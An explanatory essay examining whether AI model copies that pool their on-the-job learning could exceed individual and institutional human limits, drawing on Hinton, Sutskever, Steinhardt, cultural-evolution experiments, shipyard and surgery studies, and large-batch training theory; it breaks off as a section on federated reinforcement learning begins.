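# Pooling experience across AI copies, and whether it carries human-level imitators past human limits

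## What copies can share and people cannot

An AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run it on as many computers as they can pay for. Each running instance is a copy, and all the copies start with the same abilities. If they then learn different things, their owner can try to pool that learning, so that what one copy learned changes how the others act. People also pool what they learn, through talk, writing and demonstration, but nobody can load a colleague's ten years in a shipyard into their own head. This difference matters to AI safety researchers who hope to keep AI systems within familiar bounds by training them to imitate people. A faithful imitation of a person should have about a person's abilities, but a thousand of them learning from one another might have more.

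Suppose a company puts a thousand copies of one model to work in a thousand unrelated jobs, one in a hospital pharmacy, another with a customs broker, and so on. In a week, each copy learns about as much as a quick trainee would. The following Monday, the company runs a single model that has a week's experience of every job. That model has gained a thousand weeks of experience, a little over nineteen years, in seven days. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, tells a similar story about students. In the summary by Stellar Moments, a thousand students each take one of a university's thousand courses, and all of them come out knowing all thousand.

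The nineteen years of pooled experience are unusual because they consist entirely of first weeks. How much of that experience the merged model could use depends on how the merging works.

### Weights, gradients and trajectories

The numbers in the file are weights. A neural network consists of simple units that each add up the signals they receive and pass on a result, and a weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. Hinton describes this as voting. In a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he illustrates a small amount of learning with a unit that casts 2.5 votes instead of 2.4 on whether another should turn on.

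Training adjusts the network's weights. The training program shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output was (the error, E), and calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. Together, these sensitivities are called the gradient. The program then changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers E. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives a rule that makes each change proportional to the weight's own sensitivity: new weight = old weight − η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small constant. Developers first run this procedure on an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training, and then on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

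For a copy at work, each example is a trajectory, a record of what the copy saw and did in one attempt at a task and what resulted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, explained the usual way of learning from trajectories to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview of November 2025. The model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training then applies that one score to every action, so the model learns nothing until the end. A value function, which estimates midway how well the attempt is going, would let the model learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

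### Three ways to pool

By the weekend, the company has a thousand sets of trajectories. If the copies trained on the job, it also has a thousand slightly different sets of weights.

In pooled fine-tuning, an operator gathers the copies' trajectories and fine-tunes a single model on them. This passes on whatever training can extract from the records. Because the records hold only observations, actions and results, a quite different model could also train on them. A person or program has to mark which attempts went well. Otherwise the model could learn to repeat mistakes, such as those of a pharmacy copy that misread the same prescription for five days.

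Weight averaging can share skills that no one would know how to put in a note. Each copy trains on its own experience where it is, and the company combines the copies by averaging or adding their changes in weights, so no patient's file has to leave the pharmacy. But the pharmacy's copy and the customs broker's copy change the same weights, and where they move a weight in opposite directions, the average may suit neither job. This is interference, the loss of one skill through training on another or merging it in, and pooled fine-tuning can cause it too.

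With shared memory, the weights stay the same, and copies write notes, procedures or small programs to a common store for other copies to look up when they need them. If one copy notes that a certain customs form is rejected unless the invoice number comes first, every other copy can use that within a minute, which is quicker than any retraining. But a copy has to find the note and already be able to do what it describes. This channel is the most like a human library, and Hinton's argument about how much copies can share doesn't apply to it.

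### Hinton's argument from bandwidth

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the Bartlett interview, Hinton estimates that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that two people in conversation are lucky to transfer 10 a second. Copies of a network with a trillion connections can instead share the change each would make to every connection, and then all apply the average. Each time, they exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", as Hinton said on a 2026 podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. By his estimates, that equals ten billion sentences and would take more than three thousand years to transfer in conversation.

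Hinton's figure varies. He told Bartlett that the copies were "billions of times better" at sharing information, while the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes them as "millions of times more efficient". The difference hardly matters here, since a factor of a million would be enough.

Companies already do something like this when they train chatbots. Hinton writes in a lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that thousands of identical agents can look at thousands of datasets and average their weight changes. He gives this as the reason that systems like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. If N copies hold the same weights, and copy i finds the gradient gᵢ on its own equal share of the data, then (g₁ + … + g_N)/N is exactly the gradient one copy would find on all the data, because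 the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

But that holds only if the copies synchronise after every small step. The thousand copies in the story were apart for a week. By Friday each has taken many steps and is computing its gradients at a different set of weights, so the average of the thousand is no longer what a single learner would have reached. It may still be good, but that has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the trillion bits.

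Identical starting weights matter because the effect of each weight depends on the others in the network. For example, a tiny network can compute a number's absolute value with two units. The first multiplies the input by 1 and the second by −1, each passes on its result only if it is positive, and the network adds their outputs, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Swapping the two units doesn't change what the network computes. But averaging the original and swapped versions weight by weight makes both multipliers 0, so the output is always 0. The skill is lost because units in the same position did different work in the two networks. Copies that start from one file avoid this, at least at first, because each unit does the same work in all of them.

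Brains have the same problem as the swapped networks, but far worse. Hinton says that seeing every connection strength in Bartlett's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. In the abstract, he calls this kind of knowledge mortal because it dies with the hardware. A younger machine can acquire it only by mimicking the outputs of the older one, which is "a slow and painful process".

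Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, thought people could in principle get round this by wiring their brains together. But the implants of their day made only hundreds of connections, while some 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a single brain. In their example of what speech leaves out, an economist and a physicist may each hold half of an insight. The two could find it by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the trouble.

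### Bits sent and skill gained

The trillion bits measure the size of the network, not how much better the copies get at anything. The number would be the same if the copies had learned nothing. If a thousand copies all read the same page, each sends out its trillion changes, but together they add only one page of experience to the pool.

The copies also often have little information to share. When a grader marks a long trajectory pass or fail, the mark carries at most one bit. The gradient computed from it has a trillion entries but still contains no more than that one bit from the grader. A copy can learn more from the same record if it also trains on what it saw along the way. Sutskever told Patel that long attempts use a great deal of computing power and each return "a relatively small amount of learning". By contrast, telling an apprentice "Check the fuse first" can save them a day.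 A sentence like that holds only about a hundred bits, but it can be far more useful than its size suggests because the listener already knows nearly everything needed to use it.

People also seem to need much less practice. Sutskever gives the example of a teenager who can drive after ten hours, and says current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The following summer, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that human babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models do. Hinton's comparison is therefore between poor learners that share information very quickly and good learners that share it slowly, and sharing speed alone can't determine which group learns more. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to reach the same skill, a thousand copies pooling their experience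 perfectly in one job will only keep up with one trainee. The story of the thousand jobs avoided this problem by assuming that each copy learns as fast as a quick trainee. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted experience instead of bits when he estimated that copies of a 2030 model could gather 2,500 human years of learning in a day. This is a more relevant measure, but we would still need to know how much skill a model gains from a given amount of experience.

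### One model in every job

Patel assumed a favourable rate when he questioned Sutskever. Sutskever had just described the superintelligence he has in mind as a learner rather than a finished expert, something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel saw two ways this could lead to runaway improvement. In the first, more familiar one, the learner gets good at AI research and improves its own algorithm. In the second, instances of one model take jobs throughout the economy, each learns its job as a person would, and the model combines what they have all learned. That model can then do every job, and in Patel's words it "functionally becomes superintelligent even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software". He asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment.

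Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but that how rapid was "hard to know". He said that having many copies of a very efficient worker, with strong pressure to deploy them, could speed growth up. But he also said that the world is big and full of things that move at their own speed, and that regulation might hold deployment back, so countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. His answer was about the economy. He didn't say whether the merged model would be superintelligent, so his reply doesn't support that claim.

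Later in the interview, Sutskever disagreed with parts of this idea. He expects AI companies to specialise, because getting very good at one line of work takes a huge amount of computing and experience, and a rival won't want to start learning it from scratch. Patel objected that a single company could have an instance learn each job. Sutskever agreed that this was a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way, without explaining what would prevent it. He also doubted the value of literal copies of himself, since "you want people who think differently rather than the same." That seems right for a research team made of clones, but it is a weaker objection to a thousand copies in a thousand unrelated jobs, which are useful because they have seen different things.

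Patel's scenario depends most on continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that the full power of experience will require continual learning, "which we don't yet have". A cruder, less demanding approach is for a company to retrain its model every weekend on that week's trajectories. If the retraining works, this gives some of the same effect, but only in weekly updates.

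### Designs that stay within human limits

An imitator learns to act as a human demonstrator would, whereas most AI agents learn to maximise a reward. The simplest way to build one is to record people working on a computer, train a model to predict what they would do next, freeze its weights once the predictions are good enough, and let it act on them. This approach is attractive because everyone has long experience of what people can and can't do. Michael Cohen and colleagues have proved that an idealised imitator remains unlikely to do what the demonstrator would hardly ever do. In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a related idea called cognitive emulation, in which systems reason in human-like steps so that their overseers can follow the reasoning and know the limits of their abilities. Designs like these are imitation-bounded, meaning that the case for their safety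 depends on the system staying close to what people can do. Hinton allows that such a bound might arise without anyone designing it. He told Bartlett that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans, though he guessed that superintelligence would arrive in ten to twenty years.

Freezing the weights is a large part of what makes the simple recipe look safe, but people learn on the job, so a frozen imitator falls behind its demonstrator from the first day. If the designer lets it learn, each copy may still stay within what one person could have become, but copies that pool what they learn may together exceed that limit. An imitation-bounded design therefore needs either a ban on pooling or an argument that pooling does no harm.

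### Breadth and depth

A system can pass the individual human limit, the most that any one person can do, in breadth or in depth. It passes in breadth if it is competent at, say, a thousand trades, even though somebody has mastered each one, because no single person combines them all. Passing in depth means doing one thing better than the best person alive.

The thousand-job merger is meant to produce breadth, and almost by definition it does if interference stays low. It adds very little depth, for the reason already given about first weeks. If the company sent all thousand copies into pharmacies instead, they would together gain nineteen years of experience in one trade. Many pharmacists have had longer careers, and copies that only imitate will keep reproducing ordinary practice unless something selects the attempts that went better than usual.

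Hinton gives examples of both depth and breadth. His example of depth is chess, where he says AI is so far ahead that people will never be comparable again. His example of breadth, at least in knowledge, is GPT-4, which knows thousands of times more than any one person and learned it without pooling experience from copies at work. When Bartlett suggested training a model on his own interviews, Hinton described a case of breadth without equal depth. He said that a model also trained on every other interviewer Bartlett could find would probably get quite good, "but probably not as good as you for a while".

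Breadth and depth also call for different evidence. To show breadth, one has to test a single merged model on all the jobs and compare it, job by job, with the copies that learned only one, because merging may have lost some of what they learned. To show depth, one has to show that the model outscores the strongest human performer at one task, and give some reason to credit the pooling rather than, say, training on reward. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other, since a model could pass a thousand trainees' exams without outperforming a master of any trade, and a chess program can beat the world champion without being able to do any other job.

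Broad knowledge might still lead to deeper insight where a problem needs two fields at once, as with the economist and the physicist. Hinton expects a good deal from this. He once asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. He thinks a network with relatively few connections can hold so much knowledge only by finding what different things have in common, and that it will have found analogies no person ever saw. The compost heap answer is weak evidence for such unseen analogies, since Hinton could see at once that it was right.

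## How far human groups get by pooling through language

No one person can run a hospital or build a cargo ship, but groups do both by dividing the work and teaching one another. They teach mostly through talk, which Hinton estimates carries only about ten bits a second. Their achievements set a high baseline for judging a pool of AI copies, although researchers disagree about how much of that achievement comes from group size alone.

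### The collective brain

According to the collective-brain hypothesis, a society's technology depends on how many people learn from one another and how well connected they are, not only on how clever each of them is. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published an influential mathematical version in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago.

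In Henrich's model, every young person tries to copy the most skilled adult. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and now and then somebody outdoes the master. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defended the model in 2016. When everyone copies the best, their equation for the change in average skill per generation is

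Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another and ε is a constant, about 0.58. In a large enough group, the luckiest learner does so well that copying them makes up for the usual loss, and skill grows. In a smaller group it shrinks. If α is five times β, the group needs about 83 people to hold its own, and if α is seven times β, it needs about 600.

Each generation's gain grows with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from 10 learners to 100 adds about 2.3β, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only the same again. But the model covers a single skill, where more learners help by raising the chance that one of them gets lucky. It leaves out the division of work, which is how the thousand copies in a thousand jobs gain.

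### Fishing gear in the Pacific

Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for the predicted pattern among Pacific islands in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Earlier tests on continental peoples hadn't found it, but nobody knew how much contact those peoples had with their neighbours. Kline and Boyd took 10 island groups around the time of early European contact, counted the kinds of tool each used to get food from the sea, and scored each tool by its number of working parts. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The larger populations, such as Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones.

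Ten cases is a small sample, and the larger populations could be a result of better fishing gear, which feeds more people. A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts.

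Hunter-gatherer toolkits fit the population-size explanation less well. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American groups in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, in which groups with a riskier food supply had richer toolkits. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two supported it, including Kline and Boyd's, and six did not. Neither of the two had allowed for specialisation. A large society can support a full-time blacksmith, who gets better through practice, and that would produce the same correlation even without lucky learners.

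Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian case. The only thing the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is bone points, which take little skill, and they kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted the wrong population. The theory is about everyone who shares knowledge, and a census of one group misses the neighbours it trades and talks with. This objection is reasonable, but it means a negative result is weak evidence against the theory unless researchers have measured contact between groups, which they can seldom do for peoples of the past.

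### Arrowheads, nets and paper planes

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 laboratory experiment that controlled who could learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. After a demonstration, the students drew arrowheads or fishing nets over 15 rounds. A net earned more than an arrowhead but was harder to make and more likely to fail. Students could see their groupmates' scores and choose whose work to study.

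By the last round, many of the small groups had given up on nets altogether:

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads | Share of groups | Share expected if players chose independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

*Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a player alone would be making arrowheads at the end with probability 0.8, and the last column is based on this estimate. If n players chose independently, the chance that none made a net would be 0.8 to the power n, which is close to the observed shares. Most of the large groups' advantage in keeping the net could therefore come from having more people, any one of whom might be able to make it.

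Derex was replying to Andersson and Read (2014), whose *Group size and cultural complexity* reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex answered that their method treated players as independent when they were learning from one another. Members of larger groups were, if anything, more likely to make nets, though the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.11). Derex also accepted that numbers alone might explain why large groups kept the net, and said this was the main way group size should matter under the theory. That seems fair, but it makes this result evidence about what a group retains, and only weak evidence about how good its members become. However, the original study also reported that both tools improved more in larger groups.

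Having more people to learn from can also be a hindrance. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students make paper planes. In the main conditions, each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous "generation", with the same viewing time per plane, and then built one. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students studied one plane. It rose by only 0.22 metres with two planes and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither of these last two changes was reliable. Students copied less accurately when they had more planes to study. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too much to hold in mind, but planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

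Derex's players could pick a high scorer and ignore everyone else, whereas Fay's students had to look at every plane. This difference may be why the two experiments disagree. If so, a larger pool helps learners who can find the good examples and skip the rest.

Too much contact can also limit a group's progress. In a later experiment by Derex and Boyd, reported in Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*, players developed a virtual remedy against a virus by improving and combining ingredients. Partly connected groups got further than fully connected ones because they kept different lines of work going long enough to combine them. Copies that merge every weekend are close to fully connected, so they may lose this advantage.

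### What one shipyard learned from another

Tool counts don't measure how fast experience passes from one place to another. The classic case for studying this is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that many American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Each yard needed fewer hours of labour per ship as it built more of them. Economists call this a learning curve and usually write it as hours = a × (ships built so far)^(−b). If b is about 0.32, each doubling of that total cuts the hours per ship by a fifth.

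The formula assumes that a yard never forgets. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed for forgetting by giving each yard a stock of knowledge that fades:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here K is the stock of knowledge, q is the month's new output, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives the month. If λ is 1, K is the total output and the old formula returns. They found that λ was well below 1, which means that knowledge faded rapidly. If a yard lost a quarter of its stock each month and stopped building, it would have about 3% left after a year.

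Argote and colleagues found some transfer between yards, but only at the start. Yards that opened later were more productive than those that had opened early, presumably because they had learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was in production, it no longer seemed to gain from what the others were learning, even though building one design for one customer in wartime favoured sharing. A plausible explanation is that yards could easily share drawings, plans and methods, but not the small adjustments each made afterwards.

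Later work makes the numbers less certain. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting. Thompson had also shown, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, that the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, came with more equipment and worse ships, more of which developed fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. So part of what looked like learning was due to investment and haste. These corrections concern how much each yard learned and forgot, and don't overturn the finding about transfer, though that finding rests on the same disputed history.

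### Surgeons with two hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied every heart bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 of them, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. If surgeons carried all their experience with them, an operation at one hospital should have prepared them for a patient at a second hospital as well as an operation at the second would have.

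Huckman and Pisano compared surgeons whose number of cases at a hospital in the previous quarter differed by one standard deviation, a usual measure of spread. The busier surgeon's patients had a risk of death 0.34 percentage points lower, against an average of 1.8%. The same difference in cases at other hospitals changed the risk by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One surgeon, whom they picked as an extreme case, lost 0.7% of patients at his main hospital and 6.8% at his other one. When they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the second rate was still five times the first.

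Some skill seems to carry over between hospitals, since a surgeon's overall record also predicted how patients fared. The benefit of recent practice did not carry over. This might be because the surgeon and the staff had got used to each other, or because a hospital gives its busiest surgeons the best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for each surgeon's share of the hospital's cases, the pattern stayed much the same, but the difference between the effects of cases at the same hospital and cases elsewhere was no longer statistically significant.

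Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, found more evidence that familiarity helps. Chen studied two heart procedures and measured how often the doctor who performed them had already worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience was associated with 10 to 14% fewer deaths within 30 days.

### What doesn't go into words

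Huckman and Pisano point out that surgical teams whose members know each other well can operate with very little talk. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but can't fully put it into words. A surgeon who moves hospitals can't write it down for the new team, and the team couldn't do much with a written version.

Even knowledge that people can explain takes time to teach, usually the time of the person who knows most. A pharmacist who spent a week teaching each of a thousand trainees, one after another, would need nineteen years. Learning also takes effort. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people start with what their parents know and learn from somebody else only when that person is better by enough to justify the effort. Books and lectures reach many people at once, but they leave out tacit knowledge.

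Groups can also lose skills when people leave or die. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that small populations are more likely to lose a tool because fewer people know how to make it. If each person who knows a skill independently has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, a firm with one such person has a one-in-five chance of losing the skill that year, and a firm with three has a one-in-125 chance. Losing one skill can also make others useless. In an example from Henrich and colleagues, people who forget how to make bowstrings no longer have working bows, so what they know about arrow shafts doesn't help them.

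Copying a model's weights would avoid much of this, but the surgeons' results suggest a limit that faster sharing wouldn't remove. If part of what a copy learns is how one team works, that knowledge may not help another copy at a hospital where the staff do things differently.

### Passing a person and passing an institution

A bypass operation needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist, nurses, technicians and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. Nobody could do all of those jobs well, so the team exceeds the individual human limit in breadth. Society at large does too. History News Network's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* describes its knowledge as "beyond the scope of any single individual."

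A model that merged the experience of a thousand jobs would pass that limit too, but it might still do nothing that a thousand trained people couldn't do together. Its advantages over them would be cost, speed and perhaps the ability to link their fields. Those advantages could be large, but they need separate evidence. To test whether the model outperforms a whole hospital, and not only its best surgeon, one would have to give the model and the hospital the same patients, money and time, and compare how many patients survive.

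An imitator trained to copy a whole hospital staff is designed to exceed the individual human limit from the start, even with no pooling between copies. Its designer could still say that it stays within what people can do, but this is a much weaker assurance when "people" means an organisation. People have long experience of organisations too, but that experience includes nuclear weapons, which no one could have built alone.

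Institutions also improve, which raises the standard that copies have to beat. Huckman and Pisano cite state figures showing that 3.9% of Pennsylvania's bypass patients died in hospital in 1990 and 2.4% in 2000, a fall usually attributed to learning and better technology. The people who achieved this 38% cut in ten years had to read the journals, train their successors and get used to new colleagues. A pool of copies that matched the 2000 figure would have caught up with the hospitals of that year, but to learn faster than they did, it would have to make a similar cut in less than a decade.

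## How much experience copies could gather, and how much of it would count

If each of the 203 surgeons in Huckman and Pisano's study had a 25-year career, together they would gather about 5,000 years of experience. By Jacob Steinhardt's estimate, copies of one AI model could gather that much in two days.

Steinhardt made the estimate in 2023, in a forecast of what leading language models would be like in 2030. He expected that about a million copies of such a model could learn at the same time, each at human speed. Together they would gather a million days of learning each day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded down to 2,500. He estimated the number of copies in two ways, from the cost of training a model and from the number of people who use it.

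### Two routes to a million copies

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes some computation to process. Training takes so much computation that whoever trains a model has enough machines to run a great many copies of it. Steinhardt calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have run the finished model for about 900 billion tokens. He assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so this equals about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking.

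For 2030, he forecast a training run with enough compute for 1.8 million years of such thinking, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million years. If the run lasts 1.2 years, the same machines could then run 1.8 million / 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed. His range implies about 330,000 to 8 million copies.

The other estimate starts from the number of users. If a million people are using a chatbot at any moment, the company must already have the machines to run a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, for a total of about 50,000 person-days of text a day, or five and a half minutes per user. At the same rate, 250 million daily users would bring the total to about a million person-days.

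These person-days are longer than a working day, because copies don't sleep. A million copies work 24 million hours a day, which would take one person 12,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year. But both routes estimate how much the copies could think, and Steinhardt then treats a day of thinking as a day of learning, even though someone who talked to themselves all day at 380 words a minute wouldn't necessarily learn much.

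### The second route with 2026 figures

Steinhardt thought 250 million daily users plausible by 2030, and ChatGPT seems to have reached that number about four years early. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI doesn't publish a daily figure, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), so the calculation has to use outside estimates.

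The lowest figure comes from the analytics firm Similarweb, which counted 257 million mobile users of ChatGPT on 9 February, as reported in AIgazine's *ChatGPT Reaches 256.79M Daily Users in New Record*. At five and a half minutes each, that is just under a million person-days, or about 2,700 years of use a day. Another firm, Sensor Tower, put the app's daily users at over 400 million by early 2026, according to AIgazine's *ChatGPT App Pulls 400M Daily Users* (2026), which would make about 4,200 years a day.

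A cross-check gives a figure between the two. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower also estimated the app had a billion monthly users in May. In a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025*, ChatGPT's daily users were 36% of its monthly users. Together these give 360 million daily users, or 3,800 years a day.

All three results rely on Steinhardt's nearly four-year-old guess of a few minutes per user. Counting tokens avoids that guess. Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. At 500 tokens a minute, that equals roughly 145 million people thinking around the clock. Much of this is probably text the models read, but even if they wrote only one token in a hundred, Google alone would be running the equivalent of more than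 a million copies.

There are already enough copies, but it is much less clear what each conversation could teach them. A user who asks for help with a job application seldom comes back to say whether they got the job. Steinhardt used the example of human nature, writing that ChatGPT, with a million conversations going at once, could observe more of it in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, since a million hours is 114 years. That seems plausible for learning how people ask for things and what annoys them, but less so for learning pharmacy, where the result of a decision may appear weeks later in a different building.

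### How many attempts one update can use

The estimate also assumes that a million attempts side by side teach about as much as a million in a row. Steinhardt thought that even extreme parallel learning would lose little, because of a measurement of how noisy training is. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) examines how many examples are worth using for each update of a model's weights.

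Part of the gradient from a single example would improve the model generally, and part suits only that example. Averaging over a batch of B examples cancels some of the second part, which is noise. If the examples are independent, the variance of this noise falls in proportion to 1/B. Ten examples therefore give a better estimate of the generally useful direction than one does, but the ten-thousandth example is unlikely to change the estimate noticeably.

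McCandlish and colleagues made this exact for one small step. If training moves the weights by ε times the averaged gradient, the expected error afterwards is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here L is the error before the step, G is the true gradient, H describes how the gradient changes nearby, and Σ describes how much it varies from one example to another. The term with the minus sign is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and part of that cost is noise, which a larger batch reduces. With the best choice of ε, the improvement from one update is

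ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max is the most that one update could achieve with no noise at all. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, equal to tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). A simpler version, which is easier to measure, divides the total variance of the gradient by its squared length. When the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, an update achieves 9% of the possible improvement. It achieves 50% when the two are equal and 91% when the batch is ten times the noise scale. Small batches therefore gain almost in proportion to their size, and very large ones hardly gain at all.

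Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between time and experience:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of rounds of updates needed to reach a certain level of performance, and E is the total number of attempts. S_min is the fewest rounds needed if each can include unlimited attempts, and E_min is the fewest attempts needed if the number of rounds is unlimited. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of rounds and twice the minimum number of attempts. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight kinds of task, from recognising handwritten digits to playing video games, by training at many different batch sizes. It fitted most of the results well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten.

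### A million copies, 42 days

Suppose that a skill takes at least 1,000 rounds and at least a million attempts, and that each attempt lasts an hour. In every round, each copy makes one attempt, the copies pool what they learned, and all of them start the next round with the improved weights. If there are N copies, then E = N × S, and the trade-off becomes S = 1,000 × (1 + 1,000/N). Ignoring the time taken by the updates themselves, the results are:

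| Copies | Rounds | Total attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001,000 | 1 million | 114 years |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 83 days |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 46 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 1 billion | 42 days |

The first thousand copies make learning 500 times faster. Adding another 999,000 only halves the learning time and uses 500 times as many attempts.

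Adding more copies cannot reduce the time below 1,000 rounds of an hour each, so the minimum time depends on how long each attempt takes. If each attempt took a week, 1,000 rounds would take nineteen years.

Running each copy faster can help where adding copies can't. Steinhardt estimated that the machines for 125 copies could instead run one copy 25 times as fast. The million copies would then become 8,000 faster ones, which would need 1,125 rounds of 2.4 minutes each, or 45 hours altogether. But this works only if the hour consists of thinking, as it might in mathematics, because a faster copy would still wait just as long for a customs office to reply.

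Rounds are also much quicker when the attempts have already been recorded. An imitator that learns from recordings of people can go through thousands of updates without acting in the world, and so can a model that a company retrains every weekend on the week's trajectories. But the company can't tell from those trajectories how the improved model would have handled the same patients. To find out how it performs, the company has to deploy it and wait for the results.

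### Noisy tasks suit large pools

The critical batch size of 1,000 in the example is only an illustration. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for OpenAI's system that plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound, because they couldn't afford the runs needed to find the limit. It also counts single observations, and one game contains many of them.

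They expected the noise scale to be larger for harder tasks, especially those where rewards are rare or come long after the actions that earned them. The critical batch size also typically grew at least tenfold over a training run, as the model learned the easy things first. This supports Steinhardt, since real-world jobs have rare and delayed rewards, so training on them might use a million copies with little waste.

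But the noise scale is large in such tasks because each attempt gives little information about what to change. If the skill in the example still took at least 1,000 rounds but had a critical batch size of 10 million, it would need at least 10 billion attempts. A million copies would use their experience efficiently but take 15 months instead of 42 days. Steinhardt's argument shows that parallel learning can be efficient, but not that it is fast.

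We should also be careful about applying the formula to jobs for other reasons. It describes the best next step, which isn't always the best one for the whole training run, and it assumes the step size is well tuned. McCandlish and colleagues also trained on fairly narrow tasks, mostly with networks that are small by today's standards. A model that already knows a lot about medicine might need far fewer than 1,000 rounds to learn a pharmacy's procedures.

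### Proofs that N copies learn N times faster

Several theorems from federated reinforcement learning seem to support a more optimistic estimate than the one in the table. In federated reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards in their own environments and combine what they learn without sharing the underlying records.

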